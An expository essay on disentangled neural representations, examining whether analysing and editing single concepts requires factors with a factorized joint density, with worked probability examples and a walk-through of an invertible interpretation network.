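# Factorized joint densities in disentangled representations: when analysing and editing single concepts requires independence

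## Hidden representations, concepts and statistical independence

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden representations. For example, an image network might turn a picture of a coloured digit into 64 numbers, and every later layer works only from those numbers. Nobody chooses what each number stands for. Training adjusts the network until its output is right, and Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) point out in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* that this ties only the output units to things a person can name. Disentangled representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to rewrite the list so that separate parts represent separate recognisable properties of the input, such as the digit and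 its colour. A person could then read off the colour, or change it without changing the digit.

### Why one unit takes part in many concepts

The colour may not be encoded in a single unit, that is, a single entry of the list. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must use combinations of channels, because a layer of an image network usually has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts. They tested this mainly on the image classifier AlexNet, using BRODEN, a collection of over 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. For each concept, they found the single filter (a unit that responds at every position in the image) that best marked out the pixels showing the concept. They then trained a weighted combination of all the layer's filters to do the same job. The combination did better on average, and up to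 four times better for some colours. In a second test, on whether a concept occurs anywhere in the image, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 filters for most categories of concept and at about 15 for scenes. Many filters also helped to encode several concepts.

*Representation Learning*, a survey by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), compares this kind of code with one in which a single unit is active at a time. With $N$ units, the one-at-a-time code separates about $N$ kinds of input, whereas units that can vary separately can form up to $2^N$ patterns. The drawback is that each concept needs several units and each unit serves many concepts, which the survey takes as the definition of a distributed representation.

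A more specific hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks encode more features (properties of the input, named or not) than they have dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has an example with three colours and two units, where red is $(1, 0)$, green is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first unit is non-zero for all three colours, so using it to measure red gives $-\tfrac12$ for pure green instead of 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call such errors interference and explain that a nonlinear readout can suppress them when features are rarely active. In the example, setting negative readings to zero removes the error when only one colour appears at a time. When green and blue appear together, the reading for each is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1.

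Units that respond to several concepts, called polysemantic units, do not prove superposition. If red and green are represented by perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both colours although the directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns against inferring it from polysemantic units. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists further explanations for such units: overlap that arises in training even where there are enough units, and correlations in natural data that favour sharing units between concepts. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic units often occur in the same layer as clean ones, which respond to a single concept.

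Whether rewriting the vector can give each concept its own coordinate depends on the cause. If the axes have been rotated, rotating them back is enough, but if there are more concepts than dimensions, no rewriting into the same number of coordinates can give every concept its own.

### Concepts and factors

From here on, a *concept* is a property of the data that a person can name, such as beard, colour or tense. A *factor* is a coordinate or block of coordinates in the learned representation that should represent one concept. Papers often use the same words for both. For example, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses "ground truth factors of variations" for pose, content, location and lighting, which are concepts as defined here.

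The distinction between concepts and their hidden representations matters most when discussing probabilities. In a collection of portraits, nearly everyone with a beard may be a man, and this stays true regardless of the network trained on the collection. But whether the beard factor is statistically independent of the factor for sex depends on the representation, so it may change with the training method.

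Now write $c = (c_1, \dots, c_K)$ for the values of the concepts in some input and $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ for the factors that the network computes from that input. The representation is *disentangled* if, perhaps after reordering the factors,

$$z_k = h_k(c_k) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where each $h_k$ is a reversible function. A change in the second concept then moves the second factor and no other, and the second factor is enough to recover the second concept. Esser and colleagues state this requirement in words: each factor should vary with one and only one concept and be invariant to everything else. Looser versions exist. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) asks that a simple transformation of the representation recover each underlying factor, ideally one that uses only a few of its entries.

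Bengio and colleagues stress that disentangling also differs from invariance. A representation that is invariant to lighting discards information about lighting, while a disentangled one keeps that information separate from other concepts, so it remains available for any task that needs it. They therefore recommend separating as many concepts as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

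The one-to-one definition relates values to values, regardless of how often each combination of values occurs. Describing these frequencies requires a second set of terms.

### Joint densities, independence and their measures

When two coins, $A$ and $B$, are tossed together, their *joint density* $p(a,b)$ gives the probability of each pair of results. The *marginal density* of $A$, $p(a) = \sum_b p(a,b)$, gives the probability of each result for $A$, whatever the result for $B$. For continuous quantities such as activations, a density gives probability per unit of volume, and sums become integrals.

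Two ordinary coins give each of the four possible pairs of results a probability of 0.25. Suppose some mechanism links the coins, so that $B$ matches $A$ in nine tosses out of ten. Heads-heads and tails-tails then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed results 0.05 each. Each coin still lands heads half the time, so the linked pair has the same marginals as the ordinary pair but a different joint density.

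Two variables are *independent* if their joint density is the product of the marginals, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, for every pair of values. Such a density is called *factorized*. The ordinary coins are independent, since $0.25 = 0.5 \times 0.5$. The linked coins are not, since their joint probability is 0.45 instead of 0.25. Seeing one linked coin therefore lets us guess the other fairly reliably, whereas seeing one ordinary coin doesn't help.

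*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

$$\rho = \frac{E[ab] - E[a]E[b]}{\sigma_a \sigma_b},$$

where $E$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the linked coins have $\rho = (0.45 - 0.25)/0.25 = 0.8$ and the ordinary ones 0. Independent quantities always have zero correlation, but the converse fails. Add a third coin that shows heads exactly when two ordinary coins differ. Every pair among the three is independent and every correlation is zero, yet any two of the coins settle the third.

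The *support* of a density is the set of values that can occur, $\{(a,b) : p(a,b) > 0\}$. The support for the linked coins contains all four pairs, as it does for the ordinary coins, though two of the pairs are rare. Variables can therefore be strongly dependent even when every combination is possible. If the coins were welded together so that they always showed the same face, the support would contain only two pairs.

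The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one density $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same, and it is not symmetric. A coin that lands heads three times in four diverges from a fair coin by 0.19 bits, while the fair coin diverges from the biased one by 0.21 bits.

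*Mutual information* is the divergence of the joint density from the product of the marginals, $I(a;b) = D\big(p(a,b) \,\|\, p(a)p(b)\big)$. It comes to 0 bits for the ordinary coins, 0.53 for the linked ones and 1 for the welded ones. *Total correlation* extends this to any number of quantities:

$$TC(z) = D\Big(p(z_1, \dots, z_n) \,\Big\|\, \prod_{i} p(z_i)\Big).$$

Total correlation is zero exactly when all the variables are mutually independent. Despite its name, it measures any kind of dependence, not just correlation. The three coins above have a total correlation of 1 bit, although no two of them share any information.

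### What independence was for

Researchers wanted representations with independent parts before deep learning, for various reasons. The physiologist Horace Barlow was interested in how animals learn. To judge whether an event reliably predicts food or danger, an animal must know how often the event happens anyway. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) observes that if the variables of the animal's sensory representation are independent, the probability of any logical combination of them follows from their individual probabilities. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables need 20 numbers, while an arbitrary joint density over twenty such variables needs more than a million. Barlow's *Unsupervised Learning* (1989) concludes that independence would let an animal form associations with combinations of elements as well as with the elements themselves.

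The proposed method was to look for a reversible code that minimizes the sum of the entropies of its individual symbols, where entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, measures how uncertain a value is. Total correlation, which measures how far the symbols are from being independent, equals this sum minus the joint entropy, $TC(y) = \sum_i H(y_i) - H(y)$. A reversible code loses no information, so $H(y)$ stays fixed, and reducing the sum reduces the total correlation by the same amount.

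A code that reaches zero is a *factorial code*. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way for neural networks to find one in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992). Every unit of the code has a predictor, a small network that estimates the unit's value from all the other units. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce its error and the unit to increase it. On-off units are independent when no predictor can do better than always guessing the unit's average. The predictors have to be nonlinear, because a weighted sum of two of the three coins above would not help predict the third. Schmidhuber also required the code to be reversible. Without a requirement like this, the units could become independent simply by never changing.

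Schmidhuber expected a factorial code to have four benefits. It would represent separate objects with separate units, speed up supervised training, need less storage, and make novelty easier to detect, because a new dependence between two of its symbols would point to a previously unnoticed association. The experiments were small illustrations, and Schmidhuber suspected that the general problem might have no efficient solution.

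In signal processing, independence is an assumption about the world that helps identify the hidden causes of measurements. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defines independent component analysis as a search for the linear transformation of a set of measurements that makes the resulting components as independent as possible. In the standard example, several people talk in a room and each of several microphones records a different mixture of their voices. Because the voices come from separate speakers, a listener who finds independent components may have found the speakers. The older method of principal component analysis removes only correlations, which leaves the components determined only up to a rotation, as *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle) explains. Requiring independence removes this ambiguity for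 linear mixtures, under further assumptions about the sources, but nonlinear networks are a harder case.

Bengio and colleagues brought the idea into deep learning because they wanted representations that would carry over from one task to the next, since different tasks depend on different subsets of the same underlying concepts. They assumed, more loosely than Comon, that the explanations behind the data "tend to change independently of each other" and that only a few change at a time in a sequence of real inputs. They did not require a strictly factorized density, and their survey lists simple, typically linear dependencies between factors as a mark of a good high-level representation, with the laws of physics as its example. They noted the resemblance to independent component analysis but doubted that a linear transformation would be enough for complex data.

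In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) still held that the statistical structure of sensory messages matters, but judged that he had put too much weight on compressing it away. One reason was that about two million fibres leave the two human eyes, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, which is not what one would expect from compression. The other was that each unit in a compact distributed code is active for many different inputs, which makes estimates of how often any one input occurs unreliable. He also warned that ignoring hidden dependence can lead to disastrous errors. For example, someone who took the linked coins for independent would put the chance of two heads at 0.25 when it is 0.45. He now advised recoding hidden structure to make it explicit, and allowed that the best code depends heavily on its use.

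Esser and colleagues want to edit a representation by rewriting it as separate factors, replacing one factor, and translating the result back into the original network with everything else intact. They hold that this implies a factorized joint density. People have had reasons to want independence when predicting events, compressing messages and separating voices, but none of those reasons settles whether changing only one concept requires independent factors.

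## Why independent modification seems to require a factorized density

Esser and colleagues write that a user must be able to analyse and modify different factors independently of each other. They say this implies "a factorization of their joint density", $p(z) = \prod_k p(z_k)$, but they do not prove this. They also require that each factor be easy to sample and that points between two samples be valid, so they specify a standard normal distribution for every factor and train an invertible network to produce it.

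The argument depends on the word "independently", which here means that a user can change one concept without changing the others. Factorization concerns how often values occur together. A car's heater and headlights have separate switches, so a driver can change either and leave the other alone, but the two settings are still correlated because drivers use both more in winter.

"Modify independently" could mean at least three things. Replacing one factor at random might leave the overall distribution of representations as it was. Or the replacement might always give a possible example, however unusual. Or it might change one concept in the output and no other. A made-up collection of portraits is enough to tell these apart:

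| | Beard | No beard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Woman | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Assume for now that one factor copies sex and another copies beard, so that the factors have the same joint density as the concepts. If the two were independent, bearded men and bearded women would each make up $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ of the portraits. Their actual mutual information is 0.167 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.24 bits. Real collections can be more lopsided. *CausalGAN* (2017), which trains image generators on labelled faces, reports a dataset in which 42 per cent of all faces are male, but practically all faces with a moustache are male.

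### Redrawing a factor from its marginal density

If we replace the value of one factor, $z_k$, in every example of a large collection of representations with a fresh draw from that factor's marginal density, ignoring the other factors, the new collection has the density $p(z_k)\,p(z_{-k})$, where $z_{-k}$ denotes all the factors except the $k$-th.

Suppose that such a redraw leaves the joint density unchanged for every choice of factor. The density must then be factorized. To see this, redraw $z_1$. By assumption the density is still $p$. Redraw $z_2$ in the new collection, then $z_3$, and so on up to $z_K$. Each step starts from $p$ and ends at $p$, so the final density is $p$. But by now every factor has come from its own separate draw, and separate draws have the joint density $\prod_k p(z_k)$. One collection cannot have two different densities, so

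$$p(z) = \prod_{k} p(z_k).$$

The converse also holds. If $p$ is the product of its marginals, then $p(z_{-k})$ is the product of all the marginals except $p(z_k)$, so multiplying it by $p(z_k)$ gives $p$. Under this meaning of "modify independently", Esser and colleagues are therefore right that independent modification requires a factorized density, and a factorized density is also sufficient for it.

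The assumption has to cover every factor. If only $z_1$ can be redrawn without changing the joint density, then $z_1$ is independent of the rest, but $z_2$ and $z_3$ may still depend on each other. Checking that the factors are independent in pairs would not be enough either. The three coins in the earlier example are pairwise independent, yet in half of all tosses, redrawing the third coin breaks the rule that links them.

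Redrawing $z_k$ moves the distribution by exactly the mutual information $I(z_k; z_{-k})$, and redrawing every factor moves it by the total correlation. For the portraits, redrawing either factor alone moves the distribution by the full 0.167 nats. In a collection of 1,000 portraits, this raises the number of bearded women from 10 to 125 and lowers the number of bearded men from 240 to 125.

A user can avoid this damage without independence by drawing the new value from its conditional density, $p(z_k \mid z_{-k})$. The new portrait would then show a beard with probability $0.24/0.50 = 0.48$ for a man and $0.01/0.50 = 0.02$ for a woman, and the table would stay the same. Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing from complicated distributions, consists of such steps and works for dependent variables. So independence is needed only if the user wants to ignore the other factors when making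 an edit and still preserve the distribution.

Only some tasks require ignoring the dependences between factors. Esser and colleagues also generate new images by drawing each factor separately from its normal distribution and decoding the result. Any remaining dependence between the factors would then make some combinations too common or too rare among the generated images. *Causal Adversarial Network for Learning Conditional and Interventional Distributions* (2020) describes the same failure in a generator that takes labels as input. If a user asks for moustaches and draws the sex label separately, the generator is likely to produce women with moustaches.

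### Swapping factors between examples

Most people who edit a picture have no distribution to preserve and just want to change that picture, for example by adding a beard to a portrait. A *swap* replaces one factor of an example with the same factor from another example. If the second example is chosen at random from the collection, its factor follows the marginal density, so the swap is a redraw. Random swaps of the beard factor therefore produce a bearded woman 12.5 per cent of the time, although only 1 per cent of the portraits in the collection show one. But each of those results is still a possible portrait, which may be all that a user with a single picture wants.

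The requirement that every swap give a possible example concerns only the support. The proof about redraws carries over with "possible" in place of "equally frequent". If any factor can take a value from any other example, then a chain of swaps can assemble every combination of values that occur singly, and all these combinations must have positive density:

$$\{z : p(z) > 0\} = \{z_1 : p(z_1) > 0\} \times \dots \times \{z_K : p(z_K) > 0\}.$$

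Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues call this a factorized support in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022). Their example, like the linked coins, has a factorized support without independence. In a set of animal photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. They also argue that standard unsupervised methods conflate learning a disentangled representation with learning independent components.

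The portrait table has a factorized support because 1 per cent of the portraits show bearded women. If that 1 per cent moves to the women without beards, the second row becomes 0 and 0.50. Twenty-four per cent of portraits still show a beard, so random swaps produce bearded women $0.50 \times 0.24 = 12$ per cent of the time, always outside the support. Such an empty cell is realistic. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, drew a subsample of the celebrity-photograph collection CelebA with strongly correlated labels, in which moustaches and goatees appeared only on men.

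A cell may be empty because the combination is impossible, like a triangle with four corners, so there is no picture of it to decode. It may also be empty because the combination is missing from the data. The edited portrait could then be coherent, but the network has had no examples to learn from. In practice, the two cases are hard to tell apart. If bearded women make up 1 per cent of a population, a sample of 100 portraits has a 37 per cent chance of including none. Roth and colleagues concede that with many concepts, no dataset of realistic size would show every combination, so when they train for a factorized support, they aim only for all combinations of two factors at a time.

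### Changing one concept in the output

Most users probably have the third meaning in mind. They want to add a beard to a face by changing the beard factor, without altering the sex, lighting or expression. Let $g$ be the decoder, which maps factors to an image, and let $c_j(g(z))$ be the value of concept $j$ in that image. Replacing $z_k$ should change $c_k(g(z))$ and leave $c_j(g(z))$ the same for every $j \neq k$.

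Whether a decoder satisfies this condition at a given $z$ does not depend on how probable $z$ is. Suppose the decoder satisfies it everywhere, but the density of the factors in the collection is not factorized. If a curator discards portraits until each of the four cells holds a quarter of them, the density becomes factorized, but the decoder and the effect of every edit stay the same. So the fact that an edit changes only one concept does not imply that the density is factorized.

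A factorized density also does not ensure that an edit affects only one concept. Suppose that the network measures facial hair and uses as its beard factor a portrait's rank among portraits of the same sex, from 0 for the most hair to 1 for the least. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both men and women, so it is independent of the sex factor. The decoder can reproduce the table exactly by drawing a beard on men with a rank below 0.48 and on women with a rank below 0.02. Redrawing any one factor from its own distribution leaves the joint distribution unchanged. But changing only the sex factor of a beardless woman of rank 0.30 produces a man with a beard. The same edit adds a beard to 46 per cent of the women. The factors are independent because the correlation between beard and sex is now in the decoder instead of the density.

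One set of pictures in Esser and colleagues' results seems to show this effect. They trained a factorized representation of CelebA without concept labels, averaged the difference between bearded and beardless examples, and moved four faces along the resulting direction. In three of the four, the apparent gender also changed, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. Four faces are little evidence, and the edit moved faces along a direction rather than swapping a single factor. A direction computed from group averages will include a difference in sex whenever the groups differ in sex. Even so, the normal density they imposed did not prevent the unwanted change.

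Wang and Jordan use almost the same phrase as Esser and colleagues, "independent manipulability", but conclude that the density need not factorize. They call a representation disentangled if its dimensions correspond to features that do not causally affect each other, so correlated features can be disentangled. For example, an animal's fur colour and its number of legs may be correlated because both depend on its genes, but changing one would not change the other.

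The density matters indirectly, because a decoder learns from examples. If the collection has no bearded women, two decoders can agree on every portrait in it and still behave differently when a user gives a woman a beard. One may add only the beard, while the other may also widen the jaw. Nothing in the data rules out the second, so a guarantee that only the beard changes would have to come from assumptions about the decoder itself. A factorized support removes this gap without requiring independence, since every combination then occurs somewhere in the population.

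Independent modification therefore requires a factorized density when edits must preserve the distribution without regard to the other factors. When swaps only have to produce possible combinations, independence is a stronger condition than necessary. The density also does not determine whether an edit changes a single concept. Esser and colleagues test these last two properties by checking that factors swapped between images "still yield valid representations" and that modifying a factor alters its concept. In one test, they combined the animal-class factor of one photograph with the residual factor of another, which holds whatever the named concept misses. The decoded image showed an animal of the first photograph's class looking in the same direction as the animal in the second. Such results show that the edits work, but they are not evidence that the edits need independent factors.

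### Dividing an output's variation among the factors

Esser and colleagues also require that a user be able to *analyse* factors independently. A natural version of this is to ask how much of the variation in some output comes from each factor. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 that independent inputs allow a clean answer. For two factors, split the output $f$ as

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_0 + f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2),$$

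where $f_0$ is the average output, $f_1(z_1) = E[f \mid z_1] - f_0$ is the effect of knowing $z_1$ alone, $f_2$ is the same for $z_2$, and the interaction $f_{12}$ is whatever remains. If the factors are independent, the components are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(f_1) + \mathrm{Var}(f_2) + \mathrm{Var}(f_{12}).$$

Dividing each term by the total gives the Sobol' indices, which engineers use to find the inputs that matter most in a simulation. Suppose an output unit is 1 for bearded women and 0 for everyone else. If sex and beard were independent with the marginals in the table, the unit's variance would be 0.109, of which sex alone would account for 14 per cent, beard alone for 43 per cent, and their interaction for 43 per cent.

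Dependence spoils this even for the simplest output, $f = z_1 + z_2$. Let both factors have variance 1. If they are independent, the variance of $f$ is 2, one unit from each. If their correlation is 0.8, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = 1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.6,$$

and 1.6 of it belongs to neither factor alone. The share of $z_1$ now depends on the question. For normally distributed factors, someone who knows only $z_1$ can predict 3.24 of the 3.6, or 90 per cent, because $z_1$ also carries information about $z_2$. The same holds for $z_2$, so the two shares sum to 180 per cent. Someone who holds $z_2$ fixed and lets $z_1$ vary as it does in the data sees a variance of only 0.36, or 10 per cent.

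Hoeffding's formula does not help here. Owen and Prieur (2016) apply it to weighted sums of two correlated normal variables in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. With the numbers above, it gives $f_1 = 1.8\,z_1$, $f_2 = 1.8\,z_2$ and $f_{12} = -0.8\,(z_1 + z_2)$, so it produces an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. The variances of the three components sum to 8.8, but the variance of the function is 3.6.

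If separate analysis requires the variance of every output to split between the factors with no shared part, the density must factorize. Suppose an output adds two yes-or-no tests, whether $z_1$ lies in a set $A$ and whether $z_2$ lies in a set $B$. The shared part of its variance is $2\,[P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)]$, and if this is zero for every $A$ and $B$, the factors are independent by definition. For "is a woman" plus "has a beard" it is $2 \times (0.01 - 0.125) = -0.23$. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove the general result in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*. Provided that no group of inputs duplicates information in another, all the components of the output are uncorrelated if and only if the inputs are mutually independent.

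### What attribution methods give up when factors are dependent

Without independence, the split of $f$ is generally not unique until one adds a rule, as *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) notes. The usual rule, which goes back to Charles Stone and Giles Hooker, requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own factors, but lets the separate effects of $z_1$ and $z_2$ correlate with each other. For $f = z_1 + z_2$ this gives the sensible result $f_1 = z_1$, $f_2 = z_2$ and no interaction. Il Idrissi and colleagues report two numbers for each factor. The structural contribution is the variance of the factor's own effect, here 1, and the correlative contribution is its covariance with the other effects, here 0.8. The four numbers sum to 3.6, with the 1.6 that the factors share reported separately.

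The beard table shows how much the result then depends on the data. Here is the split for the output that is 1 only for bearded women:

| Share of variance | Sex and beard independent | Beard table |
|---|---|---|
| Sex alone | 14% | 7% |
| Beard alone | 43% | 10% |
| Interaction | 43% | 92% |
| Twice the covariance of the sex and beard effects | 0% | −9% |

Both columns have the same output unit and differ only in the frequencies of the portraits. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives a closed-form decomposition for tables like this one, using weights inversely proportional to probability. Bearded women are rare, so the interaction is 0.91 for them and within 0.04 of zero for everyone else.

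A drawback of the method is that a factor's total importance, the sum of its two contributions, can be negative. With a correlation of −0.8, the output $z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$ has variance 0.45, which the method splits into 0.60 for $z_1$ and −0.15 for $z_2$. Owen and Prieur object that a factor with no effect on the output would score 0 and so rank above one that does affect it.

Their other objection is that the method does not always apply. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, guarantee a unique split if some constant $M > 0$ satisfies

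$$p(z_1, z_2) \ge M\,p(z_1)\,p(z_2)$$

everywhere, with the matching condition on groups when there are more factors. The largest possible $M$ is 1 for independent factors and for no others. It is $0.01/0.125 = 0.08$ for the beard table, and there is none once the bearded-woman cell is empty. The condition is thus a stricter form of factorized support: every combination must occur, and none may be too much rarer than independence would make it. Correlated normal variables fail it, because combinations of a very high and a very low value become arbitrarily rare compared with the independent case. But the weaker assumptions of Il Idrissi and colleagues do cover two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, so this objection has lost some of its force since 2016. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, return to a strict condition, a density bounded above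 and away from zero on a full rectangle, and in exchange construct the components explicitly and show that the representation is stable.

Owen and Prieur propose the Shapley value instead, a rule from economics for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The method reveals the factors one at a time, records how much more of the variance each new one explains, and averages these increases over all orders. The shares are never negative and always sum to the variance, even when the support has holes. For $z_1 + z_2$, each factor receives 1.8. For the output that is 1 only for bearded women, sex receives 49 per cent and beard 51 per cent. However, each share combines interaction, correlation and direct effect in a single number. The method can also assign variance to a factor the network does not use. If $f = z_1$ and the correlation is 0.8, then $z_2$ receives $0.8^2/2 = 0.32$ of the variance.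 This is reasonable for prediction, since $z_2$ helps to guess the output, but editing $z_2$ would have no effect.

The same difficulty affects explanations of single outputs. SHAP values are a popular measure of how much each input contributed to one prediction. Ferrere and colleagues note that when the inputs are independent, sharing each component of $f$ equally among its factors reproduces these values. Il Idrissi and colleagues show that the conditional averages behind one common version of SHAP recover the components of their decomposition only when the inputs are independent.

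One can also make the factors independent before the analysis. Il Idrissi and colleagues define pure interaction effects by computing ordinary Sobol' indices on a version of the inputs with the same marginals and no dependence. This amounts to redrawing every factor, so the variance again splits cleanly, but the result describes the network's behaviour on a population in which 12.5 per cent of the portraits show bearded women. If the original collection has none, the analysis depends on how the network responds to portraits unlike any in the data. Using the original collection would be no better in that case, because the output that is 1 only for bearded women would be 0 on every portrait, and no division of its variance could reveal what it detects.

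## An invertible network that translates a representation into independent factors

To obtain the factorized density they called for, Esser and colleagues froze the network they wanted to explain and trained a second network, the translator $T$, to turn the activations of one of its hidden layers into factors and back. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, had already placed an invertible "lens" on trained models. They trained the lens so that a weighted sum of its outputs predicts labels that people supply for a few examples, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. They also proposed an interpretability score that still works when the labelled properties are statistically dependent. Esser and colleagues instead reserved a block of outputs for each concept and trained the blocks to be independent.

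### An edit, step by step

The lower layers of the frozen network turn an image into a hidden vector $v$ of $N$ numbers, and the upper layers, $G$, compute the output from it. (The paper writes $z$ for this vector, but here $z$ still stands for the factors.) An edit then takes four steps:

1. Compute $v$ from the image.
2. Translate it into factors, $z = T(v) = (z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K)$.
3. Replace one factor, for example with the same factor of another image, to get $z^*$.
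4. Translate back, $v^* = T^{-1}(z^*)$, and compute the output $G(v^*)$.

If the frozen network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, the output is an edited image. If it is a classifier, the output is the class probabilities for the edited representation.

The factor $z_0$ is the residual, which the method needs because $T$ discards no information and nobody can supply examples for every property that a layer encodes.

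Step 4 requires an inverse, and an exact inverse also makes the result easier to interpret. Without an edit, $T^{-1}(T(v)) = v$, so the frozen network gives the same output, and any change in the output must come from the edit. If the inverse were only approximate, translation errors would also affect the output. However, invertibility requires $T$ to have exactly as many outputs as inputs, so $T$ does not resolve superposition. Invertibility does not separate concepts either, since copying $v$ into $z$ unchanged is also invertible.

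### How coupling layers keep the determinant cheap

Training adjusts $T$ until the observed hidden vectors are as probable as possible, given a chosen density for the factors. The two densities are related by

$$p(v) = p_z(T(v))\,\left|\det T'(v)\right|,$$

where $T'(v)$, the Jacobian, is the $N \times N$ table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $T$ stretches a small volume around $v$. If $T$ doubles all lengths along a line, for example, it spreads the probability of an interval over twice the length, so the density of $v$ is twice the density of the corresponding $z$.

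Computing the determinant of an arbitrary map's Jacobian takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, or billions per image for a layer with 2,048 entries. Esser and colleagues avoid this by building $T$ from blocks with simple Jacobians. Each block rescales and shifts every entry, applies a coupling layer, and then shuffles the entries into a fixed random order. They use 12 blocks for hidden vectors with 64 or 256 entries and 6 blocks for vectors with 2,048.

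A coupling layer splits its input into halves, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and uses each half to rescale and shift the other. It changes the first half first:

$$\tilde h_1 = s_1(h_2)\,h_1 + t_1(h_2),$$

where the networks $s_1$ and $t_1$ compute the multipliers and the shifts from $h_2$. It then changes the second half in the same way, with two more networks that take the new $\tilde h_1$ as their input.

Suppose that $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 2$, and that the networks $s_1$ and $t_1$ return 0.5 and 1 when given $h_2$. Then $\tilde h_1 = 3 \times 0.5 + 1 = 2.5$. To undo this step, we feed $h_2$ to the same networks again and compute $(2.5 - 1)/0.5 = 3$. We never have to invert $s_1$ or $t_1$, so they can be ordinary neural networks.

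The same trick simplifies the determinant. During the first step, $h_2$ stays fixed and each entry of $\tilde h_1$ depends on only one entry of $h_1$. The Jacobian is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of the multipliers. In the code that Esser and colleagues released, each multiplier is the exponential of a number between −1 and 1, so it is never zero, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of those numbers.

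### Why each factor is standard normal

Independence alone would allow any marginal density for each factor. The standard normal also suits the other two requirements that Esser and colleagues set, which are easy sampling and valid interpolation between points. Its density falls off evenly in every direction, so the density at a point between two others is at least as high as the lower of their two densities.

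The midpoint between two draws from a 64-dimensional standard normal is usually not a typical point. It lies about 5.7 units from the centre, while a draw usually lies about 8 units away, and only about 3 draws in 10,000 come as close as the midpoint. The paper's example images are still encouraging. Straight-line interpolation between factors decodes to coherent images, whereas interpolation between the autoencoder's original vectors produces ghostly overlays of the two endpoints.

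The normal density does not determine which factor represents which concept, because any rotation of a standard normal vector is also standard normal. The network therefore has to learn the named concepts from examples.

### The training loss

Without examples of concepts, $T$ has only to make the hidden vectors probable. The negative log-likelihood of one vector, up to a constant, is

$$\ell(v) = \tfrac12 \|T(v)\|^2 - \log\left|\det T'(v)\right|.$$

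The first term draws the factors towards zero, and the second keeps $T$ from shrinking all representations to a single point. The paper prints the norm with a minus sign and without the coefficient $\frac{1}{2}$. With that sign, the loss would fall without limit as the factors grew. The released code has the correct form.

To tie a factor to a concept, Esser and colleagues use pairs of images that share it, such as two animals of the same species. Call the images $a$ and $b$ and the shared concept $k$. The factors of image $a$ follow the standard normal density. The factors of image $b$ are

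$$z_k^b = \rho\, z_k^a + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\varepsilon_k, \qquad z_j^b = \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for } j \neq k,$$

where every $\varepsilon$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\rho$, which the paper writes as $\sigma_{ab}$, is a correlation between 0 and 1. The variance of $z_k^b$ is $\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2) = 1$, so image $b$ considered alone is standard normal as well. The pair agrees in factor $k$ and is unrelated in all the others, including the residual.

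A normal variable with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ has negative log-density $(z - m)^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant. Given $z^a$, the shared factor of image $b$ has mean $\rho z_k^a$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$, and its other factors have mean 0 and variance 1. Adding the terms for both images gives the loss for the pair:

$$\ell = \tfrac12\|z^a\|^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{j \neq k}\|z_j^b\|^2 + \frac{\|z_k^b - \rho z_k^a\|^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} - \log|\det T'(v^a)| - \log|\det T'(v^b)|.$$

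For a shared factor with a single entry and $\rho = 0.9$, if image $a$ has the value 1, a partner at 0.9 adds nothing to the third term, while a partner at −1 adds $1.9^2/0.38 = 9.5$. Training averages the loss over pairs for every concept, so the colour factor has to agree across pairs of the same colour, but the loss models it as unrelated noise for pairs of the same digit.

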